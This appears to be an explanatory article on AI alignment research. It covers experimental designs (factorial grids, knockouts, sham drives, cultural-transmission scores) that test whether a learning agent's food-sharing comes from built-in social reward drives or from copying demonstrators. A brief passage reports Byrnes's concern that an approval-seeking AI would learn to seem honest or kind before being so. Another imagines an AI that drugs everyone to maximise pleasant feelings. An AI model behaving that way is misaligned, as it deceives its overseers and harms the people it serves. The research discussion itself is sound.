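# How to test whether an agent's prosocial behaviour comes from a built-in drive or from copying

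## Why the same helpful act can come from a drive or from copying

Some AI researchers hope to make learning agents kind by giving them social motives before they learn anything. Whether the motives work is hard to judge from behaviour alone, because an agent that grows up among helpful others may become helpful by copying them. The experiments that separate the two explanations combine computer simulation with designs that biologists and psychologists first used on animals and children.

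In a simulated society of agents that gather food, an agent with plenty meets a hungry partner and gives it some of its own supply. This act is prosocial, meaning that it benefits another agent, often at a cost to the actor. But every agent the giver met while growing up also shared food this way. Those older agents were its demonstrators. A demonstrator is any agent, person or recording whose behaviour a learner can observe and copy. An observer who sees only the handover cannot tell whether the giver acted from a drive its designer built in or copied its demonstrators.

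### How a learning agent comes to do anything

Most such agents learn through reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more of it. The reward function computes this number from the situation and the action. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Roland Pihlakas, 2024) uses the standard notation, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that determines the next state, and a reward function R: S × A → ℝ. Training searches for a policy that maximises the expected total of R over time, usually with distant rewards counting slightly less than near ones.

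Designers write the reward function, but it leaves much of the policy for the agent to work out. A line of code that rewards eating when hungry doesn't specify where food grows or how to reach it. The agent has to discover both through within-lifetime learning, which is the learning an individual does during its own life.

Brains may work in a similar way. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and starts from random settings. The steering part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds drives that the genes specify. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that, on this view, the learning part could learn almost anything, and the steering part determines what it has to learn.

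### What "innate" means for an artificial agent

For an artificial agent, an innate drive is a term in the reward function that the designer fixes before the agent's life begins. A goal or habit that the agent picks up later is not innate, even if it becomes hard to change. Designers can also build abilities into the architecture, such as perceiving a partner's hunger or detecting human faces. The specification is the full written set of innate social drives under test, with their triggers and strengths.

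Nobody can read a human being's specification, so arguments that a human drive is inborn have to be indirect. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes is sure that people have an inborn drive to feel liked and admired, and he offers several kinds of evidence. Small children crave admiration even when it brings them nothing. He would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career. The desire seems to exist in every culture, yet its strength varies a good deal between people and some psychopaths appear to lack it, which looks to him more like variation in sensitivity to pain than variation in a useful habit. He also points to rodent studies in which groups of cells in the hypothalamus coordinate social reactions. This evidence is suggestive, but much less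 direct than reading an artificial agent's code, where the designer can find the line that specifies the drive, delete it and run the agent again.

Knowing which drive is behind a behaviour does not tell us where the behaviour came from. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and follows it from then on. In nature the object is nearly always the mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes. They are born with the tendency to follow, but what they follow depends on who or what was nearby during those hours.

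Social drives also have to respond to things that an individual only learns about during life, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. For example, an inborn circuit has to react when an acquaintance makes a political remark that implies one is stupid, even though genes can't specify the acquaintance, the remark or the language in advance. In a simple simulation, the programmer can avoid this problem by reading the partner's hunger directly from the simulator's memory. The programmer can't do this with an AI that forms its own concepts. Even if the formula for its reward never changes, the reward it receives will depend on what it has learned to recognise as another agent's feelings.

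### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes studies human drives to learn how to design the reward function of a "brain-like AGI", his name for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by the same principles as the human brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that a research group already has one, that it pursues its reward with callous indifference to people, and that the programmers ask him what to put in the reward function instead. He considers that choice by far the most important place to intervene. Human drives sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms, so he proposes to work out how this happens and build something related, though not a faithful copy.

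Byrnes's plan relies mainly on two drives. Sympathy Reward is the reward a person gets from thinking that someone they like feels good, and it is negative when they think that person feels bad. Approval Reward is the same mechanism when the other person's feeling is about oneself. Someone who brings soup to a sick friend gets Sympathy Reward from the friend's relief, and Approval Reward from the friend's warm thoughts about whoever brought the soup. Byrnes would leave out both drives' counterparts for enemies, which make people enjoy a rival's suffering and want to pick fights.

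He wants both because he distrusts Sympathy Reward on its own. A very capable AI that cared only about pleasant feelings might strap everyone to a table and administer heroin. He argues that Approval Reward counteracts this, since in people it grows into pride, self-image and the habit of respecting what others want. It is an open question how strong each drive should be. Sympathy Reward does nothing if it is too weak and overrides every other motive if it is too strong.

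Much of this is conjecture. In the discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, science has not yet identified the groups of neurons he postulates for sorting friends from enemies. He also warns that a drive transplanted into an AI may not produce the same behaviour as it does in people, because human social instincts have always come with a human body and culture, and an AI will develop differently.

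Even in people, the drive does not always lead to helping. Someone upset by another person's distress can get relief by helping or by shutting that person out, and Byrnes expects shutting them out to become more tempting as the feeling gets worse. So an agent that walks away from its hungry partner may still have the drive. Byrnes says the plan is still very far from complete and lacks, among other things, test protocols for its assumptions.

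### What became of aintelope

In 2022 three people in Hamburg announced aintelope, an early attempt to test such drives by putting Byrnes's framework into a simulated toy world with simple learning agents. They had collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and elsewhere. They hoped to show that a few instincts could shape prosocial behaviour, ideally to the point where the agents acted as if they valued altruism or honesty.

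The *aintelope project update* (2024) describes experiments with agents that had several instincts at once, but it reports no result on prosocial behaviour. The team members had jobs and families, and their work was slow but steady. All were volunteers until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds science, began funding two of them. The team also rewrote a lot of code, held hackathons and registered a nonprofit company, which soon had trouble with its bank.

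The founder, Gunnar Zarncke, said in the interview *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke* that the team had started with its own experiments but then decided to focus on a tool that lets other researchers test their agents. Pihlakas, who had joined in 2023, published a set of such tests with some funding through the aintelope company.

One of Pihlakas's environments, Food Sharing, resembles the case of the hungry partner. Two agents share a five-by-five grid with a single food tile that only one of them can use at a time. An agent earns a cooperation score each time it lets the other eat, and the overall score also counts food, hunger and movement. Pihlakas trained several standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps each, and most of them did not learn to cooperate even though the scoring rewarded it from the start. When the layout of the grid changed between episodes,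 they averaged between roughly −82 and −90, while an agent that moved at random scored −87 and one that followed handwritten rules scored 41.5. With a fixed layout, the best learner scored about −4, compared with 48.5 for the handwritten rules.

GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, did better, scoring about 11, though Pihlakas could run only one trial. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before it sees the grid, so we couldn't tell from a high score whether it shared to raise its score or because people so often write about sharing. Food Sharing has no demonstrators, and Pihlakas did not design it to answer that question.

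The project is still going. The Foresight Institute's page on Zarncke lists a talk about aintelope at a 2026 event. On the funding platform Manifund, he describes the work as reverse-engineering the motivations of human and multi-agent systems. None of these accounts includes the demonstration the founders set out to give in 2022.

### Three origins of one act

If the agent that gave its food away lost 2 units of reward by doing so, it could be any of at least three kinds of agent.

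The designer may have built in a drive that rewards helping directly, such as Sympathy Reward. Suppose the meal improves the partner's condition by 5 units and the drive weights that improvement by 0.6. Giving then adds 3 units to the agent's reward and subtracts 2, so the agent learns to give. If the weight were 0.3, giving would add only 1.5 units, and the agent would keep its food despite having the drive.

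A copying agent doesn't need a social drive to share food. Its learning rule makes it more likely to do what it has seen others do in similar situations, and it has seen them give. Or it may have followed older agents because that was a good way to find food, and picked up sharing along with their other habits. For such an agent, the partner's hunger is only a cue to do what others did in that situation, so it would bury spare food if the older agents had done that instead.

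An agent with Approval Reward is harder to place. *Social drives 2* describes two ways in which the drive can lead to help. The first is credit. People enjoy the gratitude of someone they have helped, and when this goes well the result is a plain desire to help. The other way runs through norms. People want to live as their friends and idols think one should, and what that means in practice depends on the friends and idols. Byrnes's own list of possible results runs from honesty to ruthlessness and takes in skateboarding and halter tops. He notes that thirteen-year-olds pick up their norms from seventeen-year-olds and ignore, or ostentatiously violate, those of forty-year-olds. (This is what he calls the person-first route to a value, as opposed to a desire-first route that begins with something one already enjoys.)

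If the drive has a weight of 0.5, the partner's gratitude is worth 2, and the onlookers' admiration is worth 3, giving earns 0.5 × (2 + 3) = 2.5 units. That is more than the 2 units the agent loses by giving up the meal. If an agent with exactly the same specification is raised among hoarders who despise anyone who gives food away, the onlookers' reaction is worth −3. Giving then earns 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5 units, and the agent still loses the meal, so it learns to hoard.

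This is why the agent's sharing can't be classed as simply innate or imitated. A researcher who removes Approval Reward from the agent will see the sharing stop, and may conclude that it was innate. Another who leaves the drive in place but replaces the sharers with hoarders will get the same result, and may conclude that the agent had been imitating. Each is partly right. Like the gosling that was born to follow and learned to follow a boot, the agent was born wanting approval and learned from its society that sharing was the way to get it.

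Testing whether the agent still helps when nobody is watching also fails to settle the question. Byrnes thinks people give themselves small doses of Approval Reward just by imagining how they look to others, and he wouldn't be surprised if some do it 10,000 times a day. That figure is a guess, but if the mechanism is anything like this, an approval-driven agent could go on sharing in private. Helping in a way that no demonstrator showed doesn't prove much either. An agent can do something new and still want approval for it, just as someone who starts a new fashion hopes that friends will admire it.

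A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that Approval Reward might keep people punishing those who break norms once the practice exists, but could hardly have started it, because at first nobody would know that punishing wins approval. Byrnes replied that ordinary clashes of preference could supply the first examples. When one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, they get angry with each other, everyone learns what such anger signals, and people can then use it to show where they stand. If he is right, the drive depends on examples from outside itself, which would differ in a different society.

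Sympathy Reward also has this problem to some extent. Byrnes points out that someone may regard bees as little automatons, then start to care about them once their friends do. Upbringing can therefore affect whom an agent feels for, even when the feeling comes from a drive that the designer wrote.

It makes more sense to ask how much of the helping comes from the agent's specification, how much comes from its upbringing, and what would remain if it lived among different agents. Researchers can find out by rearing agents without demonstrators, rearing them among selfish ones, and swapping them between societies, then checking which behaviours survive each treatment.

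### What a wrong answer costs

The distinction matters in practice because a specification of an agent's drives is much easier to copy than the agent's upbringing. Suppose a designer attributes agents' kindness to their built-in drives when the agents learned it from kind demonstrators. Another team uses the same specification, raises its agents among less kind demonstrators, and gets agents that are not kind. In the scenario Byrnes assumes, many groups would be able to build brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, possibly within months, which would leave little time to discover the mistake.

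Byrnes suspects that an AI that wants approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people's immediate reactions are best predicted by how it seems. The same could be true of kindness. An agent that wants to look helpful and one that wants to help will behave alike for a long time if their demonstrators notice and reward real help.

A designer can also make the opposite error. A designer who sees agents hoard among hoarders may discard the specification, even though it contained a working drive to help that was slightly too weak to overcome the influence of the other agents.

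## Laying out the comparison groups

Avoiding both mistakes requires varying the agents' drives and their upbringing in the same experiment. Varying only one is simpler, and biologists have long done so. The early ethologists, who studied animal behaviour, relied heavily on what they called the deprivation experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) gives the example of a songbird that grows up without hearing its own species. If it sings the usual song of its species the following spring, the song is innate by this test.

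If the food-sharing agent is raised without demonstrators and still feeds its hungry partner, it can't have copied anyone, but it may not have a social drive either, because the task itself might reward helping. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulation in which one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other way to eat. The run ends if either agent stays low on energy for ten steps in a row. If agents in such a task earned reward for every step the run lasted, a purely selfish one would have a reason to keep its partner alive. Yoshida and Man's reward worked differently, and their selfish agents rarely passed food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo raised a similar worry about animals in 1921, complaining that belief in instinct led psychologists to overlook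 environmental causes of supposedly unlearned acts.

If the agent doesn't share, the result is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps agents of this type only shared by copying. But the agent may instead have Approval Reward and nobody around who admires sharing, or it may want to help but never have learned how.

Deleting the drives while keeping helpful demonstrators has the opposite problem, because it doesn't test whether the drives alone would produce sharing. If sharing continues, copying was enough to produce it, but the drives alone might have been enough too. If sharing stops, the agent needed its drives, but an agent driven by approval would have needed the demonstrators as well.

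### The grid

A factorial design solves this problem by combining every specification with every kind of upbringing. Each combination is one arm of the experiment. Y(s, d) is the rate of a behaviour among agents with specification s and demonstrators d. If the behaviour is giving food to a hungry partner, for example, the rate is the fraction of opportunities that the agents take.

| Specification | No demonstrators | Prosocial demonstrators | Selfish demonstrators |
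|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | Y(1, none) | Y(1, prosocial) | Y(1, selfish) |
| One drive removed (a separate row for each drive) | Y(−k, none) | Y(−k, prosocial) | Y(−k, selfish) |
| No social drives | Y(0, none) | Y(0, prosocial) | Y(0, selfish) |
| Sham drive | Y(sham, none) | Y(sham, prosocial) | Y(sham, selfish) |

A knockout is an agent that lacks one drive, or all its social drives, but is otherwise identical to the rest. The term comes from mice in which geneticists have disabled a gene. If the specification consists of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, there are two single-drive knockouts, so the grid has five rows and 15 arms. Including the two hostile counterparts that Byrnes would leave out of an AI raises the total to 21 arms.

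In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces all four rewards to a single hypothesised brain circuit. Which reward someone gets depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether the other person is thinking about them. A programmer who built such a circuit could knock out one drive by setting the reward to zero for one of these four combinations, without changing the rest of the circuit.

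Single-drive knockouts show which drive the behaviour depends on, but they can mislead when either of two drives can produce it alone. If agents keep helping when Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward is removed on its own, either drive may be sufficient, and only the row with no social drives will show whether they mattered. Removing one drive can also change the effect of another. Byrnes thinks people resist the urge to look away from a suffering friend partly because Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine how compassionate they look. If he is right, agents without Approval Reward could avoid hungry partners even with Sympathy Reward intact.

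Cross-fostering extends the grid with further columns, in which learners of one type grow up among demonstrators of another type and vice versa.

Yoshida and Man's study covers several specifications in the no-demonstrator column. The researchers ran each condition 20 times with the same network and learning algorithm. Agents that responded only to their own energy level rarely passed food, and agents that could also see their partner's energy level did no better. Agents learned to feed their partner when the partner's energy shortfall counted half as much as their own. This is good evidence that a drive can produce helping without demonstrators to copy, but we can't tell from it whether the same drive would still produce helping among selfish demonstrators or increase it among kind ones.

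### Four contrasts

Four differences between cells separate the possible causes.

| Contrast | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Drive effect without demonstrators | Y(1, none) − Y(0, none) | How much the drives increase helping when there is nobody to copy |
| Demonstrator pull without drives | Y(0, prosocial) − Y(0, selfish) | How much the choice of demonstrators matters to agents with no social drives |
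| Demonstrator pull with drives | Y(1, prosocial) − Y(1, selfish) | How much it matters to agents with the full specification |
| Interaction | [Y(1, prosocial) − Y(1, selfish)] − [Y(0, prosocial) − Y(0, selfish)] | How much more the demonstrators matter when the agents have drives |

The interaction also equals [Y(1, prosocial) − Y(0, prosocial)] − [Y(1, selfish) − Y(0, selfish)], which is the drives' effect among prosocial demonstrators minus their effect among selfish ones. This may be the most useful number in the experiment for a team that plans to reuse a specification in a different society, because it measures how much the drives' effect depends on the behaviour of those around the agent.

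A large demonstrator pull could mean that kind demonstrators made the agents kinder, that selfish ones made them more selfish, or both. Comparing each group with the no-demonstrator column shows which happened.

### What each cause predicts

If a direct drive, copying or Approval Reward is the only cause at work, the contrasts should have the following signs.

| Contrast | Direct drive to help | Copying | Approval Reward |
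|---|---|---|---|
| Drive effect without demonstrators | + | 0 | 0 or + |
| Demonstrator pull without drives | 0 | + | 0 |
| Demonstrator pull with drives | 0 | + | + |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | + |

The uncertain entry depends on how much the partner's gratitude is worth to the agent. In the earlier example, the approval-driven agent gained 1 unit from that gratitude and lost 2 by giving up the meal, so without onlookers it keeps the meal and the drive has no effect. If the partner's gratitude provided 2.5 units, the agent would share without any demonstrators.

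Real agents will probably mix these causes. If the effects of a direct drive and copying add up, the first three contrasts are positive and the interaction is zero. A drive strong enough to resist selfish demonstrators makes the interaction negative, because the demonstrators matter less to agents that have it. A positive interaction may come from Approval Reward, but it may also arise because a sympathetic agent might want to help and not know how until it has watched others carry food to a partner. The knockout rows can separate these explanations, because an interaction that remains without Approval Reward can't be due to approval alone.

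A discussion under *Social drives 2* suggests another case in which a drive might matter in one column but not another. The reader who doubted that Approval Reward could start the practice of punishing norm-breakers thought Sympathy Reward might, when the norm-breaking hurts someone. On that view, agents without Sympathy Reward should not start punishing such norm-breaking if they have no demonstrators, but they might continue the practice for approval if their demonstrators already punish.

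Researchers should compare individual cells, because the usual shortcut for analysing a factorial experiment doesn't work well here. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical trial of a fish-oil ingredient and aspirin that used this shortcut. It compared everyone who took aspirin with everyone who did not, whether or not they also took the other treatment. This requires fewer participants, but it assumes that neither treatment changes the effect of the other. Suppose approval-driven agents always share among sharers and never share otherwise, while agents without drives never share. The approval drive then raises sharing from zero to 100% in one column and has no effect in the other two, but averaging over the three columns would show only an overall rise of about 33 percentage points.

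### The sham drive

Deleting a drive removes the agent's concern for its partner, but it also removes a source of reward, which alone can change how the agent explores and what it learns. A sham drive replaces the lost reward with a signal of the same size and variability that is unrelated to the partner's state.

Reward can change a language model's behaviour even when it carries no information about what the model did right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable grading in reinforcement learning, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from two other families improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why. The effect seems to depend on the model's starting point. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two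 saved versions of a model on identical answers with identical random rewards. On one set of answers, the version from slightly later in the model's original training gained 13.7 percentage points on average, and the earlier one gained 2.9. In an agent built on a language model, random reward might therefore bring out kindness learned from human writing.

A researcher can build a sham drive by recording a partner's hunger in one run and using the record to calculate another agent's reward. If h(t) is the partner's hunger at step t and w is the strength of the drive, a drive to relieve hunger gives a reward of w × [h(t) − h(t + 1)], which is positive when the partner's hunger falls. The sham drive uses the same formula but takes the values of h from the record.

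Another option is to shuffle the partner's own record in time. Hunger changes slowly, so successive readings are close together, and shuffling them before calculating the reward creates large artificial jumps. If the readings have variance σ² and successive readings have correlation ρ, the differences between successive readings have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Shuffling brings ρ close to zero and the variance close to 2σ². If ρ was 0.95 before shuffling, the sham reward would have about 20 times the variance of the real one. Shuffling the rewards after calculating them avoids this but still destroys their pattern over time, whereas a borrowed record preserves both the variance and the pattern.

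Medical researchers use borrowed records for a similar purpose. In neurofeedback, people watch a display of their own brain activity and try to change it. The control group in *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* watches a recording from someone else's session, so both groups see equal amounts of apparent success. A borrowed signal can match the recipient's own by accident, for instance if all partners get hungry at the same time of day. *Activity or connectivity?*, a study of people with Huntington's disease, found very little correlation between the borrowed signal and the recipient's own brain activity. A simulation also needs a check for correlation between the borrowed hunger and the real partner's hunger.

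Distorting the signal an agent gets about its partner's energy is not enough to create a comparison group without the drive. Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to infer the partner's energy from its outward expression. Even when the part of the network that made this inference was random and untrained, partners in one environment survived much longer than with agents that had no drive to help. The researchers couldn't fully explain this. One possible reason is that even a random reading of the partner's expression changes when the partner's energy does.

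Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, cut the link more completely. In this simulation, a small, hand-built agent could carry food along a corridor to a hungry partner, and the partner's distress added to its own. The agent helped in every run with this connection in place, but never when Sanyal removed the connection or fed it an incorrect reading of the partner's energy. Sanyal uses "sham" for a control that leaves the connection intact, as in sham surgery. The agent does not learn, so these results concern how a drive affects choices and can't show what would happen over a lifetime of training.

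An agent with a real drive can increase its reward by helping, but an agent with even a perfect sham drive cannot affect its reward. This difference in control has nothing to do with kindness. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested its effect using pairs of identical copies of a small language model. One copy earned rewards by giving a particular pair of answers in a simple game, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Across eight pairs, the copies that could earn their rewards gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of their 4,096 episodes and their twins did so in 634, so the copies behaved differently despite receiving equal rewards. Afterwards, the copies that had controlled their rewards learned a new task faster in all eight pairs. In a follow-up, copies that had received no reward learned about as fast as the twins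 without control.

If agents with the real drive help more than agents with a sham drive, part of the gap could come from a general advantage in learning. One remedy is to add a comparison group in which agents earn the same kind of reward for refilling a storage tank that empties the way a partner gets hungry. These agents' reward still depends on their actions, but refilling the tank helps no one.

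Schulz's use of identical copies also solves an old problem with this kind of control. When one animal's actions determine what happens to both, the timing always suits that animal better than its partner, and testing more pairs doesn't remove the bias. Starting the real-drive and sham-drive agents from the same weights avoids it. The borrowed record should also come from agents with the same kind of demonstrators, since hunger will rise and fall differently among sharers than among hoarders.

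### What has to be equal across arms

**Task payoffs.** In every arm, the agent should gain the same amount from food and lose the same amount by giving it away. Sanyal let the agent's run continue after its partner died, so the agent got no hidden benefit from keeping the partner alive. Demonstrators can also change the payoffs. If sharers refuse to feed an agent that hoards, even an agent with no drives and no tendency to copy will learn to share, and the result will look like copying. Sharers that feed the learner also leave it less hungry than hoarders would, so it loses less by giving food away. It is safer to have the demonstrators share only with one another and to give the learner the same food supply in every arm. They can still show approval or contempt, because only an agent with a drive for approval turns these into reward.

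All agents need the same network, learning algorithm, number of training steps and senses. If deleting a drive also stops an agent from seeing its partner's hunger, the experiment can't show whether the agent fails to help because it lacks the drive or because it doesn't know its partner is hungry. Yoshida and Man dealt with this by including agents that could see the partner's energy but had no drive attached to it.

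Every learner's world should contain the same number of other agents, because a learner without demonstrators would otherwise have more space and less competition for food. In that learner's world, the other agents can move and eat without ever facing a choice about sharing. Prosocial and selfish demonstrators should be equally good at finding food, because a learner may follow the better foragers and also copy how they treat others. The simplest solution is to use one foraging program for both and change only what it does with spare food.

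### Choices to make before the first run

The number of meals handed over is a poor measure of helping on its own. Some of Yoshida and Man's agents had a drive to help but couldn't see the partner's energy, and they passed food almost indiscriminately. Agents with the drive that could also see the partner's energy gave more selectively, when it was low. Researchers should therefore count gifts to hungry and well-fed partners separately. They should also record how often an agent turns away from a hungry partner, since Sympathy Reward can produce that too.

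Fifteen arms allow 105 pairwise comparisons for each behaviour, and some will show large differences by chance. The researchers should name in advance the few that will decide the question. *ReplayLens* (2026), an experiment on how AI agents use the results of their past decisions, had seven conditions in its main comparison but designated only one contrast as confirmatory. Three are enough here: the effect of drives without demonstrators, the pull of demonstrators without drives, and the interaction between the two. Adding the last two gives the pull of demonstrators on agents with drives.

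A single overall test for interactions would be too vague. In a grid with five rows and three columns, an interaction has (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8 independent parts, and a positive result could come from any of them. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* recommends splitting such a test into contrasts that each address one theoretical question. Its example is a hypnotic suggestion that might reduce the interference from distracting words, the help from matching words, or both. Testing an interaction also takes more data than testing a simple difference, so the number of cohorts (groups of agents raised together) should be based on the interaction.

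A pilot should then check that the behaviour has room to rise and fall. In Sanyal's corridor, the agent helped at every non-zero drive strength tested when energy costs were low, but at none of the strengths tested when costs were medium or high. Someone who had tested only medium or high costs might have rejected a drive that worked at low ones.

Ceilings cause a different error. If agents with drives already share 98% of the time among selfish demonstrators, prosocial demonstrators can raise that rate by at most two percentage points, and this limit alone may make the interaction negative. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, use simulated data to show how a ceiling can create an interaction where none exists. The pilot should include the corner cells of the grid so that the researchers can adjust how much agents give up by sharing until as few of those cells as possible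 have sharing rates of 0% or 100%. They should make these adjustments before the main experiment and exclude the pilot agents from its results.

Researchers also need to choose the scale for comparing effects in advance. In another of Rohrer and Arslan's simulated examples, a mentoring programme reduces resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among office workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. Office workers benefit more in percentage points, but remote workers benefit more in proportional terms, with a 76% reduction compared with 30%. For food sharing, subtraction makes sense if the aim is to count how many more partners get fed. The choice matters less if the effect changes direction, because a drive that makes agents share more among sharers and less among hoarders will show that reversal on either scale.

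## Measuring how much an agent copies

Suppose agents with the full specification share just as often among hoarders as among sharers. If the agents can't learn from others, this result doesn't show that the drive withstood growing up among hoarders, because the agents couldn't have copied them anyway. Every arm therefore needs a separate check that its agents could copy and did.

Agents often fail to copy. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put learning agents into a game like Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making a pickaxe. Some learners could see experts trained beforehand. For others, the experts were present but invisible. The learners that could see the experts averaged 14.4 achievements per episode, and those that couldn't averaged 15.4. If the experts had hoarded resources, the learners'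 failure to copy them would have looked like a built-in resistance to hoarding.

One likely reason is that the agents rarely stayed within sight of each other. When Ye and colleagues rewarded them for staying close, they did so but earned fewer achievements. Learners also had little to gain from copying. The experts averaged only 15.8 achievements, so a learner that matched them would have beaten the learners that couldn't see them by less than half an achievement.

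### Three ways to copy

What an agent can copy depends on how it learns from others. In supervised imitation, the designer records what demonstrators did in each situation and trains the agent to produce the same actions. The agent copies hoarding as readily as sharing, but it often does badly on tasks unlike the recorded ones. Language models learn from human writing in much the same way.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. An agent that watches others feed hungry partners might infer that a partner's hunger is bad and find its own ways to relieve it, as in a study of altruism discussed later. This kind of copying is easy to mistake for an innate drive because the agent will help in situations that no demonstrator faced. But the agent learned its goal from the demonstrators, and would have learned a different one if they had hoarded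 food.

An agent can also learn to copy through ordinary reinforcement learning, without being instructed to. If the demonstrators know something useful, the agent earns more reward by following them, so it learns to follow. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) applies this idea to language models by turning training tasks into lessons in which a student model has to use feedback. An agent that learns to copy this way has no reason to copy habits that earn no reward.

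Some researchers want agents to learn their ethics from others. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes starting with a limited set of human demonstrations or simple artificial teachers, then letting agents refine the virtues they pick up through interaction. A team that combined this with built-in social drives would need to measure copying to know which had made its agents kind.

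### The GoalCycle3D experiment

The most useful tools for measuring how much an agent copies come from a DeepMind study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022). Its agents trained in GoalCycle3D, a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. An agent gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses a point for a wrong one. The order is a cycle that the agent can repeat until the episode ends. The agent isn't told the order, which changes from one episode to the next.

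With n spheres there are (n − 1)! possible cycles, and only the chosen cycle and its reverse earn points. An agent that picks a cycle at random therefore has a 2/(n − 1)! chance of earning points, which is one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five.

A scripted bot that knows the order acts as the expert. The agent can see where the bot goes but gets no record of the bot's actions. Its only reward comes from the spheres, so any copying it does is learned.

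The researchers also used expert dropout, which means hiding the expert for part of an episode. During training, the bot appeared and disappeared at random, which gave the agent a reason to remember the route. In tests, the bot was visible for the whole episode, for the first half, or not at all. The scores from these three conditions go into a measure of cultural transmission, or CT:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

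Here E is the expert's score over the episode. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays throughout, A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo is its score when the expert never appears. The researchers used new tasks for these tests because on familiar ones the agent might repeat a route it had memorised in training.

An agent that ignores the expert scores about the same in all three conditions, so its CT is close to 0. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has A_full ≈ E, A_half ≈ E/2 and A_solo ≈ 0, so its CT is about 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If it also remembers the route perfectly, A_half rises to E and CT rises to 1.

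Suppose the expert scores 20 and an agent scores 18 with the expert present throughout, 15 when the expert leaves halfway, and 4 alone. Then CT = ½ × 14/20 + ½ × 11/20 = 0.35 + 0.275 = 0.625.

This CT is lower than the 0.75 of an agent with no memory, even though this agent remembers quite a lot. If it scores at a steady rate, it earns 9 points in the half with the expert and 6 in the half without, compared with 2 in each half when it is alone. The expert's presence therefore adds 7 points per half, and the agent keeps 4 of them after the expert leaves. Its CT is low partly because it earns some points alone. Even if it had matched the expert's 20 points in both conditions, its CT would have been only 0.8.

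Agents that learn very differently can also have the same CT. If the expert scores 20, an agent that scores 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions has a CT of 0.75, and so does one that scores 15, 15 and 0. The first agent follows the expert perfectly but then forgets everything, while the second follows less well but remembers all it learned. Researchers should therefore report all three scores alongside CT.

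### Testing whether the agent used what it saw

A high CT doesn't prove copying, because the expert bot's presence alone might change how the agent behaves. To rule this out, the DeepMind team borrowed a test from animal research in which each subject sees only one of two equally good solutions to a task. In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the rewarded cycle and its reverse. Over 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown.

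The agent also copied mistakes. When the bot demonstrated a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the bot left. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the peer-reviewed version of the study, attributes this to training with experts that were nearly always right. It suggests that agents trained with a wider range of experts, including some with different goals, would learn whom to copy. An agent's response to hoarders may therefore depend on whether it has met unreliable demonstrators before.

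The researchers could not tell whether the agent had memorised a path across the landscape or the order of the spheres. To find out, they suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears. A food-sharing experiment could similarly move the hungry partner when the demonstrators disappear. An agent that carries food to the partner's old position has learned a route, while one that looks for the partner has learned something about who the food is for.

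### Why agents fail to copy

Bhoopchand and colleagues removed one ingredient of the training at a time to find out which ones copying required. They trained each version with 10 random seeds. A seed sets the agent's starting weights and the worlds it encounters.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No expert | Average score of zero; the agents learned to avoid the spheres |
| No memory | Average score of zero |
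| No attention loss | Average score of zero; the agents treated the expert as background noise |
| No expert dropout | The agents followed the expert but couldn't continue without it |

The attention loss is an extra training signal that makes the agent predict where the expert is. In more complex worlds, the agents also needed training that became harder as they improved.

An agent might therefore ignore hoarders because it can't remember what they did or because it never learned to notice them. Adding an attention signal doesn't guarantee success. Ye and colleagues tried a similar signal in their game, and CT was −0.010 with it and −0.056 without it. Both figures had a margin of about 0.08, so neither differed clearly from zero.

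An agent can also benefit from other agents without copying them. In another of Ye and colleagues' experiments, four agents learned together without an expert and reached some difficult achievements more often than agents that learned alone. The researchers attribute this to shared tools. When agents used a crafting table, they had built it themselves less than 10% of the time, compared with about 25% if they had picked tables at random. In a food-sharing experiment, food or tools that demonstrators leave behind could raise a learner's score in the same way.

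### When copying leaves no trace

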